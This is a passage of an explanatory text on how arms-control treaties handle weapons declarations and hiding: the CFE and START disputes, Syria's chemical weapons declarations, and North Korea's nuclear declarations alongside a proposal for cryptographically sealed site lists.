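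Another dispute concerned equipment that the Soviet Union admitted was in the area. It had transferred three army divisions to the naval infantry and created a new coastal defence force, then argued that the treaty did not cover naval units. It made similar claims for its Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the land-based nuclear missiles, and for civil defence. Its first declaration left out more than 6,000 weapons held by forces like these. In February 1991 it accepted that some of them counted but still excluded almost 5,500.

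The dispute was over how to read the rule, since by then everyone knew how many weapons these organisations had. The other 21 signatories rejected the Soviet reading. Under that reading, any country could have escaped the limits by assigning a tank regiment to its navy, and Baker thought this would have made them "virtually meaningless".

### The settlement of June 1991

The other governments had leverage because the treaty had not yet taken effect and its members had 90 days after signature to correct their data. President Bush refused to send the treaty to the Senate until the Soviet Union changed its position, and American officials understood that Czechoslovakia's president would withhold his signature too. In late May 1991 the chief of the Soviet general staff brought a compromise to Washington, and all 22 signatories accepted a settlement on 14 June.

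| Soviet organisation | Tanks | Armoured vehicles | Artillery | Treatment under the settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal defence | 813 | 972 | 846 | Kept, but offset by equal cuts elsewhere |
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 | Kept, but offset by equal cuts elsewhere |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 1,701 | 0 | Exempt as security vehicles, but capped |

The offsetting cuts totaled 3,738 items. The Soviet Union could modify 753 of these in the same way it had modified the earlier personnel carriers. It would destroy or convert half of the rest inside the treaty area and withdraw the other half, then eliminate an equal number of weapons east of the Urals. Half of the 933 tanks was 466.5, a figure Soviet negotiators called "absurd" and agreed to round up.

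Neither side had to give up its interpretation of the treaty. The Soviet Union accepted the cuts as a separate, legally binding obligation. It also agreed that all land-based equipment in the area would count, whichever organisation held it, unless a text provided otherwise. The naval units did not have to appear among the declared sites, so inspectors could visit them only through challenge inspections.

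For the equipment already beyond the Urals, the Soviet Union made a political pledge to eliminate at least 14,500 items, about a quarter of what it had moved. It also promised not to use the equipment as a strategic reserve. According to *Reduction Years*, a chapter in a history of the treaty's inspections, NATO states could inspect the destruction west of the Urals but had only satellites to monitor it further east. Russia later extended the deadline to 2000.

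The military risk was probably modest. According to the Los Angeles Times (1990), satellites showed many of the weapons rusting in the open in Siberia, and the Pentagon reportedly thought the Soviet Union would need two years to rebuild a force that could threaten Western Europe. Even so, any tanks that had not been destroyed could in principle return.

The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. In December 1992 its successor states declared the cuts they were required to make, which together fell short of the original Soviet total by 1,789 tanks and 819 armoured vehicles. Much of the missing equipment was in the Caucasus and Moldova. Irregular forces held some of it, some had been wrecked in fighting, and some was scrap that departing Russian troops had left behind. Governments did not want to claim equipment that they would have to pay to destroy. By November 1994 the gap for tanks had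 narrowed to 539, but the gap for armoured vehicles had grown to 1,394.

### The SS-23 missiles

A state can also take weapons out of a count by giving them to an ally. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union agreed to include the SS-23, a mobile missile, and destroyed those it had declared. In early 1990, after the fall of the Berlin Wall, East Germany disclosed that it also had SS-23s, as did Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria.

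Soviet officials said they had transferred these missiles before signing the treaty and that the missiles now belonged to the allies. The treaty bound only the United States and the Soviet Union. If the Soviet account was right, the list of Soviet missiles could have been complete without them, just as the invented state's list could be complete without the ten missiles it sold abroad the evening before signing. American officials accused the Soviet Union of bad faith for not mentioning the transfers while negotiating a ban on the same missile.

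This damaged trust more than the tank movements, which the Soviet Union had announced before the count. START left less room for such transfers. The U.S. State Department's *Protocol on Notifications*, which set out the treaty's reporting rules, required each side to report within 48 hours any transfer to another country under an arrangement that existed at signature. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Notifications*, the only such arrangement was between the United States and Britain.

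### How START made the reports depend on one another

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or START, limited the long-range weapons of the United States and the Soviet Union: land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles, submarine-launched ballistic missiles, the launchers for both, and heavy bombers. Its schedule began well before the treaty took effect.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 July 1991 | The two sides sign the treaty and agree a detailed set of data |
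| Within 30 days of signature | Each side supplies diagrams of the sites open to inspection |
| Before entry into force | Each side shows the other examples of its missiles and bombers in early exhibitions |
| 5 December 1994 | The treaty enters into force |
| Within 30 days of entry into force | Each side brings all its data up to date |
| After the new data | Inspectors check it in baseline inspections |
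| Within five days of most changes | The owner reports the change |
| Every six months | Each side supplies a full update |

The site diagrams made it harder for a state to dispute later what inspectors could see. The U.S. State Department's *Annex J* required each diagram to be to scale and to show the site's boundaries, its road and rail entrances, and every structure that was intended for the declared weapons and large enough to hold them. The parties later added rules for redrawing a boundary to exclude one of these structures. The state had to explain what it would do with the structure, and the two sides then had to agree on the new boundary and on inspections of the excluded area. Photographs of each type of missile had to include a measuring rod marked in half-metres, so that inspectors could tell whether a missile was the declared type.

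Missiles for mobile launchers were the hardest to track, so each had a serial number called a unique identifier. The owner had to report the numbers and locations of all these missiles within 30 days of the treaty's entry into force. When a missile moved between sites off its launcher, the owner had to report the move within 48 hours of its completion, giving the missile's identifier, the two sites, and the dates it left and arrived. Inspectors also monitored the factories that assembled mobile missiles and counted new ones as they came out.

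These reports had to fit together. For any site, the number of missiles at the end of a period should be

$N_{end} = N_{start} + N_{arrived} - N_{departed} - N_{eliminated}$

Suppose a base reports 20 missiles in January and sends one away for repair in March. The July update must show 19 at the base and one more at the repair plant, with the same serial number as the missile that left. An owner with a secret twenty-first missile at the base would have to keep it out of sight during every inspection. When that missile needed repair, the owner would have to move it without a report, or report it under another missile's number and then hide that other missile too.

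A lie that has to survive many checks is riskier than one told once. If each six-monthly update brought a 5 per cent chance of exposing the extra missile, the chance over START's 15 years and 30 updates would be

$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 0.79$

The 5 per cent figure is invented. As with repeated inspections, the risk builds up only if each update brings a new chance of detecting the false declaration. A missile that is never moved or inspected produces no new evidence, so its risk of exposure may hardly rise.

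The rules also covered removing weapons from the count. If a state lost a missile in an accident, it had to report the assumed place and date of the loss and, if known, the circumstances. For some Russian submarine missiles, the two sides agreed that workers would drain the fuel, drill holes in the engine nozzle and leave the airframe where satellites could see it for at least 60 days. Iraq had kept no such evidence when it blew up its hidden missiles.

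START also allowed suspect-site inspections, which looked for banned activity at places where it might occur. They were mandatory at factories producing missiles at least as large as the smallest mobile missile. But they could not establish how many mobile missiles the Soviet Union had built before the treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service, American officials were unsure of this number and feared that some missiles had never been counted.

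By 2011 the fear of hidden missiles had largely faded. After 15 years of monitoring, the United States knew much more about the Russian force, and START had made it hard to bring a secret missile into the declared force. Much of the remaining reassurance came from ageing, since any missile hidden before 1994 would have been old and probably badly maintained. Ageing would offer less reassurance about weapons that last for decades in storage.

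### The missile in the museum

In 1995 Russian inspectors noticed an undeclared, inert mock-up of a Poseidon, an American submarine-launched missile, at the Washington Navy Yard museum. It had been on display since 1980, and the United States should have included it in its list of static displays when it signed START.

At a meeting of the treaty's compliance commission in December 1995, American officials replied that they had "inadvertently" left out the mock-up and would add it at the next data update (U.S. State Department, *Attachment to the Statement by the United States Representative*, 1995).

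At the same commission meeting, the United States also supplied a new site diagram that included a test launcher in California, explained that a device at a submarine base in Georgia could not launch missiles, and accepted Russia's method of measuring the height of rail-launcher shelters. Five months later, Russia was still arguing that the Minuteman I, an old American missile whose first stage had the same dimensions as that of the Minuteman III, should count as a Minuteman III. The United States had labeled the missiles to help inspectors tell them apart.

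The United States had almost nothing to lose by correcting its data. The mock-up could not fly, the treaty did not limit it, and a regular update was due anyway. A commission also handled such questions as part of its ordinary work, and each side expected to bring its own mistakes there. Iraq had no such routine for correcting its declarations. The State Department's reply would have been much less convincing if the inspectors had found a working Poseidon in a warehouse.

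### New START

New START replaced the 1991 treaty and entered into force on 5 February 2011. Each side then had 45 days to supply its data, and inspections began 60 days after that date, so inspectors had a list to study before they travelled. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018), the database listed the numbers, types and locations of all weapons under the treaty, and the parties updated its figures every six months.

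Inspectors could now read unique identifiers on submarine missiles and heavy bombers as well as on land-based missiles. A missile found at a site other than the one listed in the database was a violation, even if the total was correct. In the first 11 months, the two sides exchanged more than 1,700 notifications, and American inspectors made 16 visits and Russian inspectors made 17.

New START dropped the permanent monitoring of missile factories, but each side had to give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuel missile left a factory. The United States accepted fewer checks partly because it already had the START records. Russia was also building fewer than ten missiles a year, compared with dozens in the 1980s, so it had few new missiles it could hide.

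The Moscow Treaty of 2002, which came between these treaties, limited deployed strategic warheads but did not define them. Each side had to declare its total only once, on 31 December 2012, and neither could check the other's figure. The limit did not apply before that date, and there were no earlier reports to contradict a false figure.

New START's definitions left some room for argument, as the CFE Treaty's had. New START defined a mobile launcher as one mounted on a "self-propelled" device, and a railway wagon does not propel itself. Some critics feared Russia could put missiles on trains and claim they did not count. Others replied that a broader definition in the same text covered any device used to launch an intercontinental missile. Russia had no such trains at the time, so nobody tested either reading.

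### Warheads were mostly taken on trust

Under START, each side calculated the other's warhead total by counting its launchers and multiplying by a number agreed for each type of missile. Inspectors could check that a missile carried no more than that number, but they did not add up the warheads actually deployed.

New START counted the actual number of warheads on each missile, but relied mainly on the owner's declaration. Inspectors could make up to ten visits a year to bases with deployed weapons. When they arrived, the host gave them a list showing how many warheads each missile at the base carried. They then chose one missile and could count its warheads, which stayed under covers that hid their design. Because the host had to give its figures before the inspectors chose, it could not adjust the figure for the missile they picked.

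According to Fetter's sampling formula, if one missile in ten carried an extra warhead, inspectors who checked ten missiles at random in a year would have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. If only one missile in a hundred did, the chance would fall to about 10 per cent.

The inspectors did not count warheads in storage, because the treaty set no limit on them. Each heavy bomber counted as one warhead, although some American bombers could carry 20 cruise missiles. Either country could therefore comply fully and still have many warheads that it never had to declare.

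The system worked best for missiles and launchers because they are large. A long-range missile needs a silo, a submarine or a specially built vehicle, and both countries had watched these by satellite for decades. The Congressional Research Service says that satellites and other national technical means supply most of the information for checking these treaties. The reports and inspections confirm that information and add detail. A satellite photograph would probably expose an undeclared silo, but few other assets are as easy to see, and satellites can detect little of a warhead in a bunker.

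### After the exchanges stopped

Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. In February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, Russia suspended its part in what Perkovich's *No Losers* calls the treaty's "transparency process", but said it would still observe the numerical limits. The United States responded that year by withholding its own data updates and notifications.

The United States and Russia used the one five-year extension that New START allowed in 2021, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Its requirements to report data and admit inspectors ended then, as did its ban on hiding weapons from the other side's satellites. A separate 1988 agreement to warn each other of ballistic missile launches did not depend on New START, but those warnings do not show how many missiles either side has.

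The two countries can still count each other's silos and submarines by satellite, and the old records remain useful for weapons that were already in service. When START expired in 2009, the Congressional Research Service expected its data to stay useful for as long as the same weapons remained in use. But the records don't cover missiles built since the exchanges stopped, or show how many warheads each side has added to older ones. If the two countries resume declarations, they will need a new baseline, unless they adopt something like the encrypted declarations researchers have proposed for use without a treaty.

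## Syria: chemical weapons declared in 2013 and undeclared material pursued since

Syria agreed in September 2013 to give up its chemical weapons, and by the end of June 2014 it had shipped out the chemicals declared for removal. But it kept or later made weapons it did not declare. Inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets in May 2026, 17 months after rebels overthrew the government of Bashar al-Assad.

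### The schedule of 2013 and 2014

On 21 August 2013, the nerve agent sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes. On 14 September, it agreed with Russia, Syria's ally, on a plan to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons. Rappler reported that the agreement headed off the strikes. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, on the day of the agreement. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects the treaty's members, then set the timetable.

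Syria sent a first account of its stock on 19 September 2013. The OPCW Executive Council's decision of 27 September, *Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013), gave it seven days to add the quantity of each chemical, the number of filled and empty munitions, and the coordinates of every site, and 30 days to submit its formal baseline declaration. Inspections had to start by 1 October, before either deadline, whereas Iraq in 1991 had to declare everything before any inspector arrived.

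The Council set most of the later dates on 15 November, in OPCW's *Detailed Requirements for the Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013). The schedule put equipment for making agents and loading them into munitions first, so that Syria could not produce more. Mustard agent and the main ingredients of nerve agents, which Syria stored separately for later mixing, came next, followed by the other chemicals. Most of the chemicals had to be destroyed abroad because Syria was in a civil war.

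| Step | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Submit the full declaration | 27 October 2013 | Syria's declaration was dated 23 October |
| Destroy production, mixing and filling equipment | 1 November 2013 | Syria finished in October |
| Remove mustard agent and the main nerve agent ingredients | 31 December 2013 | They left during 2014 |
| Remove the other declared chemicals, except isopropanol, a common alcohol | 5 February 2014 | The last shipment left in June 2014 |
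| Destroy the production facilities themselves | In stages, 15 December 2013 to 15 March 2014 | 25 of 27 by October 2017, and the other two later |

Syria was most punctual at the start. According to Naharnet, a Lebanese news site, all the declared chemicals were under seal before 1 November 2013. By October 2017, the OPCW had verified the destruction of 25 of 27 chemical weapons facilities in Syria, according to Sputnik's *OPCW Verifies 25 of 27 Chemical Weapons Facilities Destroyed in Syria* (2017).

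Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, a third more than outsiders had assumed, according to The Trench's *Syria's CW declaration*. The high figure made the declaration look candid, but it also showed that outsiders had no reliable estimate to check it against.

The removal deadlines applied only to chemicals that Syria had declared, so keeping an undeclared drum did not put it behind schedule. The OPCW could confirm that Syria had completed a stage while knowing only that it had handed over what was on its list. Inspectors had the right to visit "any and all sites", and the Council told them to inspect places that other members named. But, as with the missiles in the cave, someone had to know where to send the inspectors.

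### How inspectors found the gaps

In 2013, Syria told the OPCW that it had supplied all the information it had and carried out its obligations "with the utmost accuracy and transparency". From 2014, the OPCW's Declaration Assessment Team tested that claim. Syria amended its declaration several times over the next decade, but the main gaps remained. The OPCW's May 2026 monthly report, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme*, lists 26 issues raised since 2014, of which seven are resolved. The other 19 involve potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions.

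The team relied on samples, documents and interviews. A sample can show that a site once held a chemical not declared there, even after the drums are gone. Inspectors can check documents against the declaration, and former staff can tell them which building or year to ask about.

The OPCW's work in Syria depended on access that the Assad government controlled. In 2021 the OPCW proposed a round of consultations in Damascus for May. Syria did not reply until August, suggested October, and then refused a visa to a team member who had visited repeatedly over the previous seven years, according to Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021). The OPCW offered a short meeting in The Hague instead, but said this could not replace a full visit.

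The strongest evidence of a gap in Syria's declaration came from chemical attacks. In April 2020 OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin twice in Al-Lataminah, in Hama province, in March 2017, and had dropped chlorine on the town's hospital between the two attacks. Abdulghany, in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, a commentary published by the Syrian Network for Human Rights, explains that the Council took this as proof that the 2013 declaration and subsequent destruction had not covered the whole programme.

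The sarin attacks exposed a gap in Syria's disarmament even though nobody had found a hidden store. They did not show whether Syria had kept the sarin since 2013 or made it later. Chlorine is weaker evidence because states may lawfully keep it for industrial use.

On 9 July 2020 the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the three attacks and all its remaining chemical weapons, and to resolve the open issues. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the OPCW's members suspended its rights to vote, stand for election to the Council and hold office. The Oman Observer reported a vote of 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions. Russia, China and Iran voted against.

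### What Syria gained by finishing quickly

Syria's main reward was that the United States did not bomb it, and that reward began before Syria had submitted a full declaration. While its declared chemicals were being removed, the threat of strikes gave Syria a reason to keep the shipments moving. After June 2014 it had no declared chemicals left to bargain with, and other governments had little left to offer in return for a complete account.

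Since the reward had already arrived, only the penalty could deter hiding. If $s$ is the chance that discovery leads to punishment, the declare-or-hide rule becomes

$p \ge \dfrac{V+qE}{V+sF}$

With the invented values used earlier, the threshold is still 0.6 if punishment is certain. If only one discovery in three leads to punishment, the threshold rises to 1, so hiding is the better choice unless detection is certain.

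Syria had good reason to think $s$ was low. The Council had promised to meet within 24 hours if Syria fell behind or failed to cooperate, but the decision then required it only to consider referring the matter to the UN Security Council, where Russia had a veto. L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* describes the eventual suspension of those rights as largely symbolic. The United States did strike Syria to punish it for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and a chlorine attack on Douma in 2018, but not for the gaps in its declaration.

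This helps explain why Syria had little to lose by hiding weapons, but not why it wanted them. The obvious reason is that it was fighting a war and was willing to use them. According to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*, some of the bombs found in 2026 match those used at Al-Lataminah and Khan Shaykhun. So $V$ was well above zero, unlike in South Africa and Iraq once their weapons were gone. Assad might have held some weapons back under any schedule.

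The declaration also risked exposing Syria's sites to attack. The OPCW had to pass Syria's information about the sites, including their coordinates, to all member states within five days, under confidentiality rules, and one of those states had just threatened to bomb Syria. This risk could explain why Syria left out a site in 2013, but not why it used sarin in 2017.

Russia's protection mattered mainly because it reduced the expected penalty. In 2013 Russia pressed Syria to disclose its stock, since the alternative was an American attack. Later it denied that Syria had used chemical weapons, and in November 2017 it vetoed extending the mandate of the joint UN–OPCW body that assigned blame for attacks. Russia's support was therefore conditional, and Syria could rely on it more once the declared stock was gone and the immediate threat of strikes had passed.

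Poor records probably explain some of the gaps, since 19 of the 26 issues were still open in late June 2026 even though the government that replaced Assad's has little reason to protect his secrets. But that government has also given inspectors more than 60,000 pages of documents, many of which the OPCW had been unable to see for over a decade. Poor records also cannot easily explain the bombs and rockets at several undeclared sites.

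Putting removal first was probably right. If the OPCW had insisted on a complete declaration before any chemicals moved, about 1,300 tonnes would have stayed in a war zone, where the army could have used them or armed groups could have seized them. But once the chemicals were gone, Syria had almost nothing to gain by resolving the remaining questions. A separate reward for completeness might have helped, but it is hard to say what the United States could have offered Assad during the war. The United States would also have struggled to keep a threat of air strikes credible for years over discrepancies in a declaration.

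### What inspectors have found since Assad fell

The OPCW's director-general visited Damascus in February 2025 and spoke of a reset after "eleven years of obstruction", as Global Issues' *Syria* (2025) reported. The new authorities could blame the weapons on their defeated enemy, so they had little to lose by disclosing them. They also stood to gain, because Western countries made cooperation with the OPCW a condition for lifting sanctions and giving economic aid, according to *Syria's Unresolved Chemical Weapons Threat*, by the Israeli research institute Alma.

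OPCW teams began visiting sites in March 2025. By late November they had visited 19, only four of which the Assad government had declared. In March 2026 the OPCW reported that it had begun a full inventory of the programme's sites, equipment and munitions. Its staff left Syria on 17 March because of the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, and a team returned to the field in early May.

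That team found dozens of undeclared munitions in the northern coastal and central areas. Syria's OPCW ambassador, Mohamad Katoub, reported more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, along with raw ingredients for sarin, according to Hit 96.7's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons programme recovered*. The UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The matching design links the rockets to the programme behind that attack but does not show when they were made.

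On 15 June Syria amended its declaration to add facilities, materials, munitions and storage sites. The amended declaration came to include 42 of the aerial bombs, and in August the OPCW verified that Syria had destroyed them. This was the first verified destruction of Syrian chemical weapons since 2014, according to a report by Syria's state news agency, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026). The bombs may have been empty, since the plan the Council approved in July was for verifying the destruction of "Category 3" weapons at Al-Qutayfah, and that category covers unfilled munitions.

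Laboratories have also confirmed chemical warfare agents in buried barrels. Samples taken in August 2025 contained one agent and one of its breakdown products, and samples taken from the same barrels in January 2026 contained a second agent.

The OPCW has information that more than 100 locations besides the 26 declared may have played some part in Syria's chemical weapons programme. As of May, it thought at least four of the places it had visited might need to be declared. In early November, a team identified what the OPCW believes is equipment for producing or using chemical weapons. Another 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site in the Aleppo area, and the Syrian army has opened an investigation.

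Between March 2025 and May 2026, inspectors visited just over 20 locations. At that rate, another 100 would take five or six years, though the OPCW and Syrian ministers have since agreed to speed up.

The conditions set in 2021 required Syria to resolve every open issue before regaining its voting rights in the OPCW. In November 2025 the members agreed that the Council could take progress into account instead, and the OPCW restored the rights on 9 July 2026, before Syria had met the original conditions. Syria received part of its reward for opening sites and handing over records, but it still had to complete its declaration. This is weak evidence that partial rewards produce disclosure, because the new government had already been cooperating since early 2025.

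In October 2025 the Council allowed quicker on-site destruction of remnants in exceptional cases. Quicker destruction makes theft and accidents less likely but could destroy evidence of who carried out the attacks, so the OPCW is working with Syria on procedures to preserve that evidence.

Israel bombed chemical weapons sites after Assad's fall, saying it wanted to keep the weapons from extremists. Inspectors may now have to use fragments to work out what those sites held, as they did with the missiles Iraq blew up in 1991. Flatoff (2026), in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, quotes Katoub as saying the strikes have complicated the search and he does not believe Syria will ever have "a 100-percent accurate declaration".

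## North Korea and the proposal for a sealed declaration

North Korea has made two nuclear declarations that other governments could not confirm, one in 1992 and one in 2008. A hostile power could have used a complete declaration to decide where to strike. To avoid this problem, three researchers proposed in 2019 that North Korea commit itself to a full list of its weapons and sites at the start but reveal the entries a few at a time.

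### The plutonium that did not match

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect only on 10 April 1992. On 4 May it submitted its baseline declaration of nuclear material. The declaration included less than 100 grams of plutonium, which North Korea said it had separated from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990.

Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste from the plant. The mix of isotopes in plutonium depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor, so plutonium and waste from the same operation should match, but these did not. The results suggested that there had been several operations, and that there was plutonium North Korea had not declared and waste that inspectors had not seen. In a briefing to the UN Security Council, published by the IAEA (1993), Hans Blix compared the samples to "two gloves which don't match".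 Inspectors could not tell from the analysis whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

The inspectors looked for the waste because it is much harder to hide than the plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but separating one kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Satellite photographs showed two likely storage sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex. At one, inspectors had seen a one-storey building in September 1992, but photographs from its construction showed a lower storey that landscaping had since hidden. At the other, workers had covered the site with earth, removed the road and planted trees.

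North Korea refused to let inspectors take samples at either place. According to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), North Korea objected that the sites were military and that the agency was using information from a third party. The IAEA offered to discuss ways of protecting military secrets. On 9 February 1993 it formally requested a special inspection, its version of a challenge inspection. It had never before requested one at an undeclared site. On 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT.

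Fear of attack does not explain this refusal well, though North Korea cited an American and South Korean military exercise then under way. Both sites were inside a complex that inspectors already visited, and the IAEA had photographs of them. Samples would have revealed little about where to bomb but a good deal about how much plutonium North Korea had made.

In 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. This deal, the Agreed Framework, put off checking the 1992 declaration until much later. The GAO, the US Congress's auditor, warned that removing or altering the waste in the meantime could destroy critical evidence. North Korea replied that monitoring the waste belonged to the later stage. When North Korea disabled the IAEA's seals and cameras in 2002, the agency still could not confirm that the declaration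 was correct or complete, according to its *Report by the Director General*.

### The declaration of 2008

Under a later agreement with the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea, North Korea promised to declare all its nuclear programmes by the end of 2007. The declaration it delivered in June 2008 covered its plutonium but did not give the number of its bombs or describe the uranium enrichment programme that American officials suspected. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant that it could hardly have developed from nothing in two years.

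The United States had promised to take North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism in return for the declaration. After receiving it, American officials wanted agreement on how to verify it before they removed the country from the list. North Korea accused them of adding a condition and stopped disabling its plants. The United States removed North Korea from the list that October, relying partly on spoken assurances about inspections. The talks failed in December because North Korea would not agree in writing to sampling.

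Both sides had grounds for complaint. North Korea had submitted its declaration and then found that the reward depended on a further condition. The United States had received an incomplete declaration and, after granting the reward, had less leverage to get the declaration checked.

### Why a list of sites is dangerous

American plans called for North Korea to declare much more than it had in 2008. The declaration was to give the location, type and status of every nuclear weapon and describe the places where North Korea made, tested, stored and deployed them. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, the 2019 proposal by Philippe, Glaser and Felten, expects a full declaration to cover 100 to 200 sites.

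A state planning to destroy North Korea's arsenal in a surprise attack would have to hit almost all of it at once, because a single surviving missile could destroy a city. If North Korea kept missiles at 40 sites and the attacker knew of only 30, a strike that destroyed all 30 would still leave ten. North Korea would lose that protection if it honestly declared all 40 sites. If the talks then collapsed, it could move its missiles, but it could not easily move its tunnels and factories.

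Carlson, a former head of Australia's safeguards office, expects North Korea to resist giving inspectors nationwide access. He suggests easing its fears by stressing that inspectors would have only the powers set out in the agreement. But narrower powers would make undeclared sites harder to investigate.

### How the seal works

Fetter would have the state hand over an encrypted list, while Philippe and his co-authors would have it keep the list and publish only a hash, a short code that commits the state to a text without revealing it. Anyone can compute the hash of a text, and changing one character of the text produces a completely different code. With a sound hash function, nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the text or find two texts with the same code. A typical hash is 256 bits long, or 64 characters in the usual notation, so North Korean diplomats could bring the hash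 of their whole declaration to the talks on a slip of paper.

A single hash of the whole list would be of limited use, because the state would have to reveal everything to prove anything. The proposal therefore uses a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one remains. Suppose a list has four entries with hashes $h_1$ to $h_4$. If $H$ is the hash function, the published code is

$R = H\big(H(h_1,h_2),\,H(h_3,h_4)\big)$

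To prove that the fourth entry was on the list, the state reveals that entry's text along with $h_3$ and $H(h_1,h_2)$. The other side computes $h_4$ from the text, combines it with $h_3$, combines the result with $H(h_1,h_2)$ and checks that it gets $R$. The other side learns nothing about the other three sites.

For North Korea, Philippe and his co-authors lay a grid over a rectangle that spans six degrees of latitude and seven of longitude. The points are one minute (a sixtieth of a degree) apart, which gives $7 \times 6 \times 60^2 = 151{,}200$ points. North–south neighbours are just over a mile apart, and east–west neighbours are slightly closer. Each point's address is two binary numbers. For example, the point 420 steps along and 360 steps down has the address 110100100 101101000. These 18 bits also give the point its own fixed place in the tree, because each bit determines which branch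 to take at one of 18 forks.

The state fills in an entry for every point. If there are 200 sites, more than 99.8 per cent of the entries record "no site". Each entry also includes a long random number, because otherwise the other side could hash "no site" and look for matches among the codes it receives. A second random number, supplied by an outsider, proves that the state wrote the entry after receiving that number. The state can hash an entry's warhead and missile counts separately, which lets it reveal a site's location first and its contents later.

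### Proving that a site is in or out

If American analysts suspect that a tunnel holds missiles, they give North Korea the coordinates, and it has to open the entry at that address. It supplies the entry's text and 18 hashes totaling 576 bytes, one for each fork on the entry's path through the tree. It cannot present the entry for an empty field elsewhere instead, because that entry has a different path.

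If the entry describes a missile site, North Korea has proved that it declared the tunnel, and inspectors can visit when the schedule reaches it. If the entry is empty, North Korea is committed to the claim that nothing relevant is there, and inspectors need to visit to test that claim. Philippe and his co-authors argue that the risk of such a challenge gives North Korea a reason to declare everything from the start.

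An agreement would have to limit the number of challenges, because a side that could ask about every point would soon have the whole list. Each challenge also reveals something about the challenger's intelligence, so the challenger may be reluctant to ask.

A seal can prove that a declaration has not changed, but not that it is true. A state that leaves a cave off its list can still prove for years that the list is unaltered. Inspectors would need outside evidence to find the cave, because visiting 1,000 points drawn at random from the whole grid would give them less than a 1 per cent chance of hitting one particular hidden site.

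A seal would not have settled the 1993 dispute either, because the IAEA already knew which two places it wanted to sample and North Korea would not let it. A seal might have helped with the years of delay that followed. Philippe and his co-authors would let a state seal its production records too. If North Korea had done so in 1992, it could not have rewritten those records while it waited for the late stage of the Agreed Framework, although it could still have disturbed the waste.

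### What sealing does to the incentive to hide

For the invented state, an open declaration carried a 0.2 chance of losing 10, an expected exposure cost of 2. Suppose the state instead seals the list and opens a third of the information at each of three stages. Suppose also that the 0.2 is the chance that the deal collapses and the other side attacks, spread equally over the points after each part. The expected cost is now

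$\dfrac{0.2}{3}\left(\dfrac{10}{3}+\dfrac{20}{3}+10\right) \approx 1.33$

With three inspections and all the relief at the end, honesty is worth $6a - 1.33$, where $a$ is the chance the state gives to receiving that relief. Hiding is still worth $3.072a - 0.88$. The state will declare honestly if $a$ is at least about 0.15, compared with about 0.38 for an open list. A government that thinks the promise of relief will probably be broken might still make an honest sealed declaration.

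Dividing the list into smaller parts helps a little more. With $n$ equal parts the loss is $qE(n+1)/2n$, which is 1.1 for ten parts and never falls below 1. Dividing the list doesn't help if the danger is concentrated at the end, when the whole list has been opened.

The calculation also assumes that inspectors are as likely to find the cave after seeing a third of the list as after seeing all of it. This is doubtful, because a full list lets them compare sites with each other and with production and transport records. If sealing reduced the chance of finding the cave from 0.2 to 0.17 on each visit, the state would need to put $a$ at about 0.41 or more, which is slightly worse than with an open list. The benefit of sealing therefore depends heavily on keeping inspections effective.

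### Who chooses which entries to open

Philippe and his co-authors note that the United States would gain more confidence if it could pick sites at random, while North Korea might prefer to start with sites that are already known or less sensitive. Suppose a sealed list of 150 sites has 15 false entries, for example because they understate the number of missiles. If inspectors check 20 sites at random, they have about a 90 per cent chance of reaching at least one false entry. If North Korea sets the order, it can leave those 15 until last, and inspectors will find nothing wrong at the first 135 sites.

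Letting the declarer choose which sites to open first makes both disclosure and hiding safer. Suppose the invented state puts only sites the other side already knows in the first third of its list. Opening that part does no harm, and if the remaining danger is split equally between the other two parts, the expected loss from exposure falls to 1. But if the first inspection then has no chance of finding the cave, the overall chance of detection falls from 0.488 to 0.36, and the state will be honest only if $a$ is at least about 0.65.

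Purely random selection might expose the country's most sensitive base in the first draw. One compromise is to group the sites by sensitivity and draw at random within each group, starting with the least sensitive. Inspectors could trust the declaration for each group once they had sampled its sites, but they would still know little about the groups to come.

Almost every point on the North Korean grid is empty, so drawing points at random would rarely select a declared site. To make a random draw of sites practical, the state would also have to seal a numbered list of them and prove that the list matched the grid.

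### Proving that silos are empty

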